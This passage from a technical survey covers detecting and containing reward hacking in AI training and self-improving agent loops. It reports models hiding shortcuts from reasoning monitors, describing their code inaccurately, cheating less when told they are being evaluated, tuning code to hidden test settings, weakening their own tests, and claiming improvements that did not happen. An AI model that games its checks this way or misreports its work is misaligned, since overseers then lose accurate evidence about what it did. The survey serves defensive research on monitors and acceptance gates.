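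Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and the 26% increase applies to hacks directly. Of those, 89 would appear in the model's reasoning and 11 would not. By the end there would be 126 hacks, with 80 in the reasoning and 46 missing from it. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement even though the number of hacks grew by about a quarter. A monitor that read all the reasoning and caught every mention would still have found 80 hacks, but it would have missed about four times as many as at the start.

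An operator can guard against this by comparing how often the reasoning mentions a shortcut with how often the finished work contains one in the same log. If mentions fall but shortcuts don't, the reasoning has become worse evidence. Keeping reasoning out of the reward altogether is safer, although even at the start of Google's run, someone reading the reasoning would have missed about one hack in nine.

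Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than any current model. He adds that nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not yet exist. A miss rate measured on one model may therefore not hold for its successor.

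A model's account of its finished work can be wrong too. In November 2026, peralice tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a new benchmark of tasks that tempt a model to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). The model cheated so rarely that peralice at first took the flagged cases for grader errors, and the model's descriptions of its solutions supported that reading. But the code used different numbers from the descriptions, which changed what the solutions did. On one task, telling the model that the environment was part of an agent-behavior benchmark lowered its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work, but they are a reason to check a model's explanations against its code and to measure a monitor's miss rate on logs from ordinary runs.

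### How early the reasoning earns the reward

A shortcut can be detectable from a model's reasoning even when the text seems harmless. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) introduces TRACE, a method based on the idea that a model exploits a loophole when that is easier than solving the task. TRACE cuts the model's reasoning off at different points and measures how much reward the model can already get from the part it has written. It then calculates the area under the curve of reward against reasoning length.

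The table shows invented rates of earning the reward for two models.

| Share of reasoning kept | Honest solution | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 25% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Both models earn the same final reward, but the area is about 0.39 for the honest solution and 0.81 for the shortcut. In one example, the problem's ID number revealed the answer. The model used it without saying so and wrote out reasoning that looked like ordinary work. A monitor reading the text could easily accept that reasoning, but the model would already have had the answer after a small part of it.

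TRACE detected such cases better than monitors that read the reasoning. The comparison used F1, which combines the share of hacks a detector catches with the share of its alerts that are correct. On this measure, TRACE improved on the strongest 72-billion-parameter monitor by more than 65% in math and on a 32-billion-parameter monitor by more than 30% in coding.

The method detects saved effort, so it should work best when a shortcut replaces the task. It is less suited to the biases in CHERRL, where the policy could answer the question properly and then add a sentence praising the answer. It might also miss a persuasive but empty essay if writing one takes as much reasoning as writing a good one.

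The area can rise during training because of real learning as well as a shortcut, since a model that has become better at a type of problem may need fewer steps to solve it. One way to tell these apart is to remove the suspected loophole, for example by replacing the ID numbers with random ones, and measure the area again on the same problems. The model should still earn its reward early if it has learned the task, but not if it relied on the loophole.

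## Accepting or rejecting each change, with rollback

When evidence from a judge, a hidden test or a log suggests that a change exploits the metric, the loop needs a rule for handling that change. One such rule is an acceptance gate, which compares each candidate with the current version and keeps the better one. Rejecting a candidate amounts to rolling back one step. A loop that archives older versions can roll back further.

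In *Scale and Selection*, Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested a loop in which one coding agent controlled a simulated robot arm and a second agent rewrote the first one's prompts, tools and control rules. When the loop kept every rewrite, success on the training tasks fell from 42% to 34% within ten rounds. With a gate that accepted only rewrites that increased the number of successes on the same 100 trials, success on separate tasks rose from 51% to 67% over 30 rounds. The gate accepted only eight of the 30 rewrites. With 100 trials per measurement, the difference between two success rates has a standard error of about seven points. The fall of eight points could therefore be chance, but the rise of 16 probably isn't.

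The gate needed those 100 trials. With five trials per round, training success rose from 20% to 40%, but the final version succeeded on only 47% of the separate tasks, slightly less than the starting version. With ten trials, training success reached 70%, but success on the separate tasks reached only 54%.

### Changes that win on the score and lose elsewhere

A gate that compares visible scores will also accept exploits. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026), three frontier models rewrote programs for graphics chips, and the loop kept any version that ran faster on a few known settings. Of 53 winning programs, 16 did not show their gain on a setting the loop had not measured. Gallego read all 16 and classed two as harmless because the hardware was already near its limit on the new setting. Most of the others had code tuned to the measured settings. One program by Claude Opus 4.7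 ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on those settings but 0.90 times as fast on the new one.

An average can also rise while a change breaks cases that used to work. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, designed a gate that compares the two versions item by item. Let w be the number of items that only the candidate solves and ℓ the number that only the incumbent solves. The gate computes

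p = Pr[Bin(w + ℓ, λ/(1 + λ)) ≥ w],

where Bin is a binomial count and λ sets how many newly solved items it takes to make up for one broken item. The gate accepts the candidate only if w is greater than λℓ, p is small, and the share of previously solved items that broke is below a cap.

Suppose λ = 1. A candidate that fixes eight items and breaks none has p = 0.004. One that fixes 28 and breaks 20 raises the average by the same amount, but its p is about 0.16, so the gate would probably reject it.

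Across 20 pairings of a model with a benchmark, changes that passed an ordinary average-score gate made the agent fail between 2.4% and 45.6% of the items it had already solved. SAGE lowered this share in 19 pairings. A gate that rejected every change would lower it to zero, so the final scores are better evidence. These averaged 8.7 points higher with SAGE, and 6.2 of those points came from the item-by-item comparison without the significance test.

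A rejected change may still contain something useful. *GRASP* (2026) limits how many items a change may break. If the best candidate within that limit still breaks something, the model tries to make the change apply to fewer situations. The narrower version replaces the original only if it scores higher.

### How strict a gate should be

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compares five gates on three benchmarks with two models, in runs of 30 rounds. The simplest accepts any candidate with a higher validation score. PACE tests each change separately for a real gain. SGM-H and SGM-B limit the chance of any wrong acceptance during a run. The paper's own gate, TRUST, limits the share of accepted changes that do unacceptable harm. The table gives averages over the six pairings of model and benchmark.

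| Gate | Accepted changes that were not improvements | Real improvements accepted | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 |
| SGM-H | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 |
| SGM-B | 0% | 0% | 0.0 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 |

SGM-B made no wrong acceptances only because it never accepted a change. TRUST rejected about 86% of the real improvements and still finished with the highest average. Many of the improvements it missed were probably small, and a loop that rejects a good idea can propose something similar later. An operator therefore shouldn't judge a gate by its false-rejection rate alone.

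The simplest gate also did surprisingly well, with a final gain only 1.2 points below TRUST's. The standard error of that difference is about 0.9. Many of its wrong acceptances must have done little damage, and some may have been harmless changes that were indistinguishable from losses on the 300 test questions. TRUST had a clearer advantage in stability. The largest fall during a run averaged 5.0 points with the simplest gate and 0.05 with TRUST.

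TRUST multiplies the evidence from successive test items, starting from 1. If the candidate is at least ten points worse than the incumbent, the product averages at most 1, so it reaches 100 at most 1% of the time. The first-round threshold is 100 with the default settings and no adjustment for context. In later rounds, it depends on how much of the error budget is left and how many changes the gate has accepted. The guarantee is loose because it allows up to 30% of accepted changes, on average, to lose ten points or more. It also relies on an assumed correction for reusing test items.

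### SEAL

These gates all use tests that the agent can't rewrite. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, studied agents that could. The agents wrote programs to play Atari games, and in each of ten rounds they could edit both the program and the tests that judged it. The researchers' gate, the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL), leaves the agent its own tests but bases the decision on a hidden audit:

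1. The agent submits a new program and new tests.
2. The system rejects the submission if it fails basic validity checks.
3. The system runs the agent's tests and records the score, which doesn't affect the decision.
4. The system plays hidden game instances with the incumbent and the candidate, which gives audit scores b and c.
5. It calculates a tolerance, δ = max(δ_min, ρ|b|), from a minimum δ_min and a fraction ρ of the incumbent's score.
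6. If c ≥ b − δ, the new program and its tests replace the old ones. Otherwise, the old program and the old tests both stay.
7. The agent learns only whether the gate accepted the submission.

If ρ is 10%, δ_min is 1, and the incumbent's audit score is 20, the tolerance is 2 and any candidate that scores at least 18 passes. The tolerance keeps small random differences from blocking harmless changes, but it permits a slow decline because each candidate is compared only with the latest incumbent. Ten accepted changes that each lost the full tolerance would bring the score below 7. An operator can prevent this by also comparing each candidate with the best earlier version.

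The rollback covers the tests as well as the program because the agent reads the test results when it plans its next edit. If the system restored only the program, the agent would continue with tests written for the discarded version. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to robots, where an old grasping program may not work with a newer model or memory format. The operator should therefore save and restore all the parts as one compatible bundle. Restoring the software cannot undo physical damage, such as a crushed object, so the robot's trials also need limits before the gate makes its decision.

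### The limit on evidence the agent can see

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any gate that uses only evidence visible to the agent, such as its tests, outputs and explanations. Let P₊ be the distribution of that evidence when a change is sound, and P₋ its distribution when the change makes things worse. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₊ and P₋ assign to the same event. Then

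false-rejection rate + false-acceptance rate ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋).

A gate accepts a change when the evidence falls in some set S. Its false-rejection rate is 1 − P₊(S), and its false-acceptance rate is P₋(S). These add up to 1 − [P₊(S) − P₋(S)], which is at least 1 − TV because the difference in brackets can't exceed TV.

Suppose the only evidence is whether the agent's tests pass, and they pass for 95% of sound changes and 90% of harmful ones. The total variation distance (TV) between the two pass/fail distributions is 0.05, so the false rejection and false acceptance rates must add up to at least 95%. Accepting every change that passes gives 5% false rejections and 90% false acceptances. Rejecting every change gives 100% false rejections and no false acceptances. A stricter rule reduces false acceptances only by increasing false rejections, and a more capable judge can't bring the sum below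 95% with the same evidence.

The same limit applies when a hidden audit's results are added to the evidence. An audit helps only if its results differ between good and bad changes. The formula doesn't determine how large TV is in a real loop, where the agent's transcript contains much more than a pass or fail. If the transcript clearly shows which changes are bad, a gate that uses it can work well.

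### What SEAL did in the Atari games

Guo and colleagues first ran seven models on five games without any gate. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, but 15 scored below random play in a hidden evaluation. Six of those 15 were Pong programs that were hardly worse than random, with the minimum score of −21 compared with −20.7 for random play. The other nine included programs that scored zero in games where random play earns points.

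Stricter rules for the agent's own tests did not help reliably. In the game Breakout, one rule let the agent strengthen its tests but not weaken them, and another required each new program to beat a trivial one. Each rule left four of six models with a lower average score than no protection. With SEAL, all six scored higher than without protection, with Gemini 3 Flash rising from 7.9 to 30.0.

Rollback helps only if the loop has already produced a version worth restoring. SEAL improved the final score in nine of 12 further comparisons on three other games and tied in two. Both ties were in Pong, where two models never found a program that scored above −21.

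SEAL's advantage could have come from the hidden audit or simply from rolling back rejected changes. A smaller Breakout experiment compared the two, giving each of four models the same number of proposals in every condition.

| Gate | Mean final score | Mean fall from peak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| Agent's own tests, with rollback | 13.9 | 0.5 |
| SEAL | 15.4 | 0.4 |

Rollback with the agent's own tests produced 6.2 of the 7.7 points that SEAL gained, or about 80%. The hidden audit added only 1.5 points, and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash the agent's own tests did slightly better than the audit. In this experiment, most of the benefit came from keeping a good program once the agent had found it.

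The larger Breakout experiment had a different result. For the five models with results in all three conditions, the average final score was 9.8 without a gate, 9.6 with rollback based on the agent's own tests, and 21.6 with SEAL. This experiment didn't equalize the number of proposals across conditions, and it had only three runs per condition, with widely varying scores. The two experiments support using a hidden audit with rollback, but they don't establish how much the audit and the rollback each contribute.

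In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SEAL accepted a harmful change because the audit was wrong. The change raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, while true performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL then rejected all 19 later candidates, whose audit scores were between 5.7 and 8.0. The gate blocked much worse changes, but it also kept the inferior version for the rest of the run. If the operator had archived the earlier program, they could have restored it after a later, larger evaluation.

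### Claims of progress in an agent loop

For many products, user response is the evidence that matters. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) asked an agent to increase signups on a small website. A simulator that the agent couldn't access calculated signups from features such as page size and the number of steps. The researchers tested three kinds of gate, each in three runs of six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles.

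The agent described its change as an improvement in all 54 cycles, but signups did not rise in 56% of them. The first gate relied on the agent's claim to judge each change. The second used a stronger model that read the complete files, the changes and its own past verdicts, and was instructed to reject when unsure. The third accepted a change only if simulated signups rose.

| Gate | Bad changes accepted | Real improvements rejected | Mean peak signups | Mean final signups |
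|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's claim | 100% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model as judge | 40% | 38% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulated signups | 0% | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The last gate can't make errors, because it uses the same simulator that defines an improvement. Of the changes the judge accepted, 44% reduced signups. It approved a redesigned page with a list of benefits, which reduced signups by 23, apparently because the page had become too large. Both the redesign and the judge's reasons for accepting it were plausible, but nothing in the files showed how the simulated users would react.

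One run accepted changes based on the agent's claims that they helped. Signups started at 33 and reached 104 after three cycles, in which the agent removed unnecessary steps and wrote a clearer page. It then added a line about other users, as well as an email field and a testimonial. Each addition lowered signups, and the run ended at 91, but the agent still recorded six improvements. Rolling back each change that lowered signups would have kept the site at 104.

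Park and Choi also ran a control task where the judge had all the information it needed. The site had to meet five written requirements, such as having exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of copy. The same judge accepted every useful change and rejected every useless one. In an earlier version of the experiment, where part of its input was cut off, 17% of the changes the judge accepted were useless. The agent's own claims remained unreliable, since half of the changes it called improvements did nothing to meet the requirements. A transcript-reading judge can therefore be enough when the files contain the evidence of success.

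This is a small preliminary study with one agent model. The judge's error rates come from 18 cycles, in which it accepted four of ten bad changes and five of eight improvements. A judge that accepted nine of the 18 at random would do at least that well about a third of the time. The actual rate at which the judge rejects improvements could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%. The size of the effect also depends on how the researchers built the simulator, which gave immediate results without noise.

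At least one of the judge's recorded mistakes is debatable. The judge rejected removing an email verification step because this would attract unverified signups. The change added seven signups in the simulator, so it was scored as an improvement, but a real business might agree with the judge. A loop gated on outcomes can still optimize too narrow an outcome.

### What the agent should learn from a decision

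Detailed feedback from a gate could help the agent propose better changes, but it could also help the agent exploit the audit. Guo and colleagues tested this on Breakout with a version of SEAL that changed only one thing, showing the agent the audit scores after a rejection. The average final score was lower for five of the six models and the same for the sixth. Across all six, it fell from 21.5 to 15.4.

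Much of that difference came from Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, which fell from 35.1 to 12.7. Its three SEAL runs varied so much that this figure is very uncertain. If revealing scores had no effect, all five changes would go in the same direction about 6% of the time. The result gives no sign that revealing scores helped the agents, but it doesn't prove that doing so harmed them.

Park and Choi also found little benefit in having their signup gate return the number of signups along with its decision. The mean final result was 113.0 with the number and 110.0 without it, and the ranges overlapped, with three runs each. In earlier experiments with machine learning agents, one-bit feedback was also enough.

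Leaks can also come from the task description. For three tasks in Gallego's study, the instructions mentioned the setting used for the hidden check, and some models wrote a special branch for that setting and passed. When Gallego removed the information and repeated the runs, these branches disappeared. On one cryptography task, GPT-5.5's program had run at 2.31 times the original program's speed on the hidden setting, but after the change it ran at only 0.68 times.

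A good default is to tell the agent only the decision from the hidden audit and to give detailed explanations only from tests it is allowed to see. Wei and colleagues used a similar setup, in which the second agent could read full records of the training trials and the reasons for recent rejections but never saw the separate tasks. Even one-bit answers make an audit less reliable over many rounds, as the section on repeated checking explains.

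### Testing the gate on the changes it will see

A gate has to judge small differences between the incumbent and its candidates, so testing whether a verifier correctly ranks a varied set of programs can be misleading. *When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term improvement fidelity for how well the verifier's preferences match real improvement on the changes that the loop proposes.

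Let Δ_V be a change's improvement according to the verifier and Δ_* its improvement in actual use. One measure of poor fidelity is the reversal rate, the share of changes with Δ_V > 0 that have Δ_* < 0. This rate can provably be 100% even when the verifier is almost perfect overall.

A verifier's high overall correlation with true quality doesn't guarantee good decisions about individual changes. For example, suppose 100 programs have true quality spaced evenly from 0 to 1, and a verifier scores all of them correctly except for two neighbors, whose scores it swaps. Its average error is 0.0002, and its rank correlation with the truth is above 0.9999. But if the loop keeps proposing to replace the better neighbor with the worse one, the gate will be wrong every time. Each mistake lowers quality by only 0.01, and a real loop is unlikely to propose the same bad change forever. If the verifier's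 error is at most ε for any program, it can misjudge a change by up to 2ε, so the gate is guaranteed to get the direction right only for changes larger than 2ε.

Fidelity can also fail because the environment reacts to the new version. In simulated games of Leduc poker, the reversal rate was 2.5% when opponents had one step to adapt and 51.7% when they had eight. An audit that ended before the opponents adapted would have approved many changes that later proved harmful. In 51 of 90 test cases from two poker games and a set of multi-agent simulations, none of the verifier's top choices were among those that worked best in use.

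Because realistic tests take a lot of resources, Wang, Yuan and colleagues developed a method that runs them on the candidates where the result is most likely to change the decision. In a driving simulator with eight candidates and four realistic tests, the method's choices fell short of the best available one by an average of 0.0055, compared with 0.0435 when candidates were tested at random. The method also helped in Leduc poker but made little difference in a simpler poker game, and the main result in the multi-agent simulations was inconclusive. All of this evidence comes from simulations.

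An operator can measure a gate's fidelity by getting gold scores for a random sample of the changes the loop proposed. The sample has to include rejected changes, because false rejections occur only among them. If the gate rejects about 40% of real improvements, estimating that rate to within ten percentage points takes a sample containing about 90 real improvements. That is five times the 18 cycles in which Park and Choi tested their judge on the signup task.

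## Stopping a whole run and the cost of stopping too early

An acceptance gate can reject every new candidate while the loop keeps running and costing money, so ending the run takes a separate rule. That rule has to distinguish a run that has finished improving from one that is between improvements, and every rule in use sometimes gets this wrong.

### Fixed budgets and score thresholds

Most loops stop after a set number of rounds. This requires no measurement, and a well-chosen number can be hard to beat. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares stopping rules on nine runs in which a student model learned from a teacher model. Stopping every run at step 40 gave an average accuracy of 33.13%, only 0.10 points below the average of the runs' peaks. Stopping each run after a set drop in KL divergence ended the runs at step 49 on average and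 left accuracy 1.09 points below the peaks. But the comparison favors step 40, because the researchers identified it from the same nine runs and did not test it on new pairs of models.

A budget that suits one run may not suit the next. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied reinforcement learning on coding tasks and found that the onset of detectable reward hacking varied substantially between training recipes and between repeated runs. It then used a few smaller runs to build a simulator that predicts the distribution of onset times for a new recipe, with an error of 11.3% for the median. Even a perfect median would be a poor budget, because half the runs would pass onset before reaching it and the other half would stop early. Stopping at the 10th percentile would let only one run in ten pass onset, but would stop the other nine early. The simulator may be more useful for choosing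 a recipe. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva used it to compare curricula built from the same training scenarios and found some that trained 96.6% longer without hacking.

The stopping point can also depend on the score. Hammar and colleagues assume that the expected gain from another round shrinks as the score rises. If a round costs c and a full point of score is worth β, the best policy is to stop once

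β × (expected gain in score from one more round) ≤ c.

If a round costs one cent and a full point is worth 50 cents, the loop continues while the expected gain is above 0.02. This rule is equivalent to a score threshold that is the same in every round. On 50 new programming tasks, the threshold did better than any fixed number of rounds from one to six, for all three models and all four values of β. But the rule treats the score as true quality, so an exploit that pushes the score over the threshold ends the run and becomes the final output.

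### Waiting for a plateau

A plateau rule stops a run when its score has not improved for a set number of rounds. One version in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) returns the best checkpoint after two rounds without improvement in held-out accuracy. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) proposes a rule for loops in which one model writes and another criticizes. The loop stops only when the answer has stopped both changing and improving, because a loop can settle quickly on a poor answer.

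Runs often improve again after a plateau. The AIDE² run accepted only seven of 99 rewrites. If those seven had fallen at random points, a rule of stopping after ten straight rejections would almost certainly have ended the run before its last improvement. A judge that wrongly rejects good changes can also make a run look finished.

The training schedule can also cause a plateau. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) traces one to a shrinking learning rate, which made each update change the model less. The researchers resumed training from the plateau with a constant learning rate, and accuracy under lenient grading rose from 0.300 to 0.408 over 2,000 more steps.

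The choice of measure also matters. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), agents trained for 50 passes through their data usually reached their lowest validation loss, a measure of how well a model predicts held-out examples, within the first few passes. The loss then rose, but the agents' success rate could keep improving much later, including on tasks harder than those in training. Stopping when the loss began to rise would have missed the best checkpoints.

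### Counting declines

Stopping after k straight declines ends a run only when its score is getting worse, so a run that has merely stopped improving continues. In the invented seven-round run, stopping after two straight declines in the gold score ended the loop two rounds after that score peaked.

Noise can produce the same pattern. If true quality is flat and each check has independent noise, three successive scores are equally likely to fall in any of six orders, one of which is two straight declines. Over six such checks, the chance of two straight declines somewhere is 52%, and the chance of three is 11%. Waiting for a third decline prevents most of these false alarms but delays stopping by one check. False stops are most likely in runs that improve slowly compared with the noise.

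The rule also ignores the size of a decline. Two drops of 0.1 points stop the run, but a single drop of 40 points does not.

### Adding up the evidence

Cumulative-sum detection, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence, so a large drop counts for more than a small one. Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, adapted it to loops that rewrite an agent's prompts or written skills. Their detector compares the candidate with the incumbent on every validation item. It sets X to 1 if only the candidate solves the item, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 otherwise. It then multiplies its evidence that worthwhile improvement has ended by

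1 + λ(ε − X)

for each item. Here ε is the smallest average gain worth another round, and λ controls how strongly each item counts. The alarm fires when the evidence reaches 1/δ.

With 200 items, ε = 0.01, λ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the alarm fires when the evidence reaches 20. A candidate that fixes five items and breaks 15 multiplies the evidence by about 7.5, and two such rounds raise it to 56. A candidate that fixes five and breaks five multiplies it by only 1.2, so the alarm would take 16 such rounds to fire. If a candidate fixes 15 and breaks five, the evidence shrinks to about an eighth of its previous value.

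The detector starts a new total every round and uses the largest, so early gains can't hide a later stall. The round in which the largest total began is an estimate of when improvement ended, and the loop returns the version from just before that round. In the main experiments, the detector adjusted λ using past results. The table shows three runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Benchmark | Stopped at round | Tokens saved | Test accuracy, full run | Test accuracy, version returned |
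|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 4 of 40 | 91.6% | 82.00% | 82.43% |
| GSM8K | 4 of 40 | 89.8% | 98.20% | 97.40% |
| OfficeQA | 8 of 16 | 48.4% | 33.72% | 32.56% |

None of the differences in accuracy is statistically clear, but the OfficeQA result is consistent with a loss of almost nine points, which would be a serious false stop. The alarm never fired on a fourth benchmark, SpreadsheetBench, where validation accuracy rose from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds, with gains as late as round 11.

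In the LiveMath run, the detector stopped at round 8 and returned the version from round 1. In the full run, the loop accepted a new skill at round 16 with an instruction to answer "A" without reasoning. This greatly raised the validation score because the benchmark's correct answers were unevenly distributed. Yin and colleagues point out that the detector doesn't identify reward hacking and stopped only because improvement had already ended. If the loop had found the same trick in round 2, the detector would have counted it as progress. To detect exploitation with CUSUM, an operator has to run it on hidden scores.

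With δ = 0.05, a run that keeps improving by at least ε per round is guaranteed to go at least 20 rounds, on average, before a false alarm. This does not limit false stops to 5% of runs. A detector with a 5% chance of a false alarm in every round would just meet the guarantee, but it would wrongly stop 87% of improving runs within 40 rounds. The actual rate may be much lower, but a single improving run with no alarm isn't enough to estimate it.

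### A guarantee against falling quality

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule that provably stops before true reward starts to fall. As in the theorem on hackable rewards, each policy is a point in the space of action frequencies, and the proxy and true rewards each increase in a fixed direction.

Suppose the operator knows that the angle between these two directions is at most θ. If training moves the policy at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the angle between that movement and the true reward's direction could be as large as φ + θ. True reward can fall only if this angle exceeds 90 degrees, which requires cos φ < sin θ. The operator should therefore stop when

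proxy gained per unit of distance moved < sin θ × (the proxy's steepest possible rate).

If θ is 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5, so training stops when the proxy rises at less than half its steepest rate.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids with up to 14 squares on a side. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, and stopping early could not have helped in the rest. The rule prevented every fall, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could start to fall, even though most of the others would still be rising.

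The guarantee holds only if the operator's upper bound on θ is correct. If the bound is too low, true reward can fall as far as it would without the rule. The claim that the stopping point is best in the worst case also assumes that the proxy's rate of gain declines steadily along the path. If it doesn't, the rule still prevents a fall in true reward but may stop earlier than necessary.

It also requires the frequency of every action in every state. For a language model, that means every possible next token after every possible text, which nobody can compute exactly. An operator could instead track the gain in the proxy per nat of KL. A fall in that rate is a reasonable warning sign, but the theorem doesn't cover its use as a stopping rule.

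### Two straight declines in a simulator

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed error rates for a rule that stops a run after consecutive declines in score. The system extends the software that schedules training jobs on a shared cluster. It reads scores from regular evaluations that training does not optimize. After two consecutive declines, it ends the job, keeps the best checkpoint and frees the GPUs for other work.

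The researchers tested it on 200 simulated fine-tuning jobs and repeated the test with five random seeds. About 80% of the jobs used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model trains against a reward model. About 60% of the RLHF jobs were designed to exploit that reward model, but the rules being compared had no data on which ones. In the table, precision is the share of stopped jobs that were exploiting the reward model, and recall is the share of exploiting jobs that the rule stopped.

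| Rule | Precision | Recall | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every RLHF job at 50% or 65% of its length | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| EvalStop, two straight declines | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the last column as the share of healthy RLHF jobs that each rule stopped. That can't be right for the fixed cutoff, which stops every RLHF job and so would be listed at 100% rather than 64.5%. The lower figure makes sense only as a share of all healthy jobs, including other kinds of fine-tuning that the cutoff doesn't stop. If EvalStop's figure is also a share of all healthy jobs, EvalStop stopped about 2.3% of healthy RLHF jobs.

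The usual measures of a cluster's performance don't capture the harm from those false stops. Stopping RLHF jobs halfway cut the average completion time by 45%, compared with 9% for EvalStop, so an operator who looked only at speed would choose the halfway cutoff. The loss-based rule performed poorly because the loss levels off at about the same point in healthy and exploiting jobs.

More noise in the evaluations made EvalStop less accurate. In the simulator, exploitation lowered the evaluation score by 0.10 to 0.30 after its peak. With noise of 0.01, EvalStop made no errors. At 0.05, precision was 91.3%, recall was 88.9% and false stops were 7.2%. At 0.12, precision was 81.1%, recall was 69.6% and false stops were 14.0%.

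The rule was also sensitive to how many declines it required before stopping a job. Each simulation had about 92 exploiting jobs. Requiring one decline stopped 127 jobs, so at least 35 of those stops were wrong. Requiring two stopped 93 jobs, requiring three stopped 57 and so missed at least 35 exploiting jobs, and requiring four stopped only two jobs. This is partly because the simulator evaluated RLHF jobs after every 15% of training and placed the peak between 55% and 75%, which left few evaluations in which four declines could appear.

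More frequent checks saved more computing. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24.1% of the planned computing, compared with 9.9% for every 15% and 0.7% for every 30%. Extra checks also give noise more chances to trigger the rule, but the study doesn't report false stops for these schedules.

These results show how well the rule works when runs have the shape it was designed to find. The simulator's exploiting jobs always peaked and then declined, healthy jobs kept rising apart from noise, and the noise was independent from one check to the next. Real healthy runs can dip for several checks, and in real exploiting runs true quality can level off without falling. The simulated evaluation also measured true quality with random noise, whereas a real held-out judge may give high scores to the same exploits as the reward model. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is replaying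 the rule on logs from real training runs.

### How false stops add up

As with the drift detectors described earlier, a stopping rule's precision depends on how common exploitation is. Suppose 10% of runs exploit their metric, and a rule stops 90% of those runs and 5% of healthy ones. Out of 1,000 runs, it stops 90 of the 100 exploiting runs and 45 of the 900 healthy ones, so a third of its 135 stops are wrong.

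This calculation treats 5% as the false-alarm rate for the whole run. If the rate instead applies to each of 20 independent checks, a healthy run has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of reaching the end. If 900 of 1,000 runs are healthy, about 577 of them are stopped by mistake, and these make up at least 85% of all stops.

Limiting false stops to 5% of healthy runs over 20 checks would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per check. Alternatively, waiting for two alarms in a row would reduce false stops from 64% to about 4.5% in the same example.

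Successive checks often aren't independent, because they reuse the same prompts or the same judge. This reduces the number of runs with at least one false alarm, but also makes a second alarm less informative. A judge that wrongly gives a new style of answer low scores will probably do so at the next check too. The confirming check should therefore use fresh prompts and, if possible, a different kind of evidence.

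### How sure to be before stopping

The amount of evidence an operator needs depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the run has passed onset, given everything the operator has seen. Let F be the net gain forgone by a false stop, and H the harm of continuing after onset. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and continuing has an expected cost of pH. Stopping is the better choice when pH > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

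p > F/(F + H).

For example, suppose an alarm fires during the invented seven-round run, and the operator doesn't know whether the run is at round 2, with one useful round left, or at round 3, with three harmful rounds ahead. Suppose also that the computing for each round costs the equivalent of 0.05 points of quality.

Stopping at round 2 gives up a gain of 0.3 but saves computing worth 0.05, so F is 0.25. Continuing from round 3 to the end lowers quality by 0.8 and uses computing worth 0.15, so H is 0.95. The operator should stop if p is above 0.25/1.20, or about 21%.

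Saving every version lowers H to the 0.15 spent on computing, because the operator can let the run finish and then go back to round 3. The threshold then rises to 0.25/0.40, or 63%. This works only if the operator can later identify round 3 as the best version, which requires gold scores because round 6 has the highest proxy score.

F is lower if the operator can pause the run, examine it and continue from the same point, because a false stop then wastes only the effort of examining it. Suppose F is 0.05 in this case.

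| | Only the latest version saved (H = 0.95) | Every version saved (H = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping is final (F = 0.25) | 21% | 63% |
| The run can resume (F = 0.05) | 5% | 25% |

If 10% of runs exploit their metric, an alarm from the rule with 90% recall and 5% false alarms means p is 67%, which is high enough to stop in all four cases. If only 2% do, p is 27%. That still justifies a pause, but an operator who has saved every version and can't resume should let the run continue.

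In *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) combined early stopping with saved checkpoints in a search for good training settings. They ended a trial if its KL divergence rose too quickly, or if its reward fell sharply or stayed at zero for several steps in a row. They set strict thresholds to avoid ending promising trials. Checkpoints let the search continue a promising trial with a larger budget without repeating earlier training. Accuracy was 88.17% with the full method, 86.35% without early stopping and 84.84% without checkpoints. These rules catch training that has become unstable or never gets started, but a run that exploits its metric usually has a rising reward, so it would pass the reward checks.

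### What a perfect rule could gain

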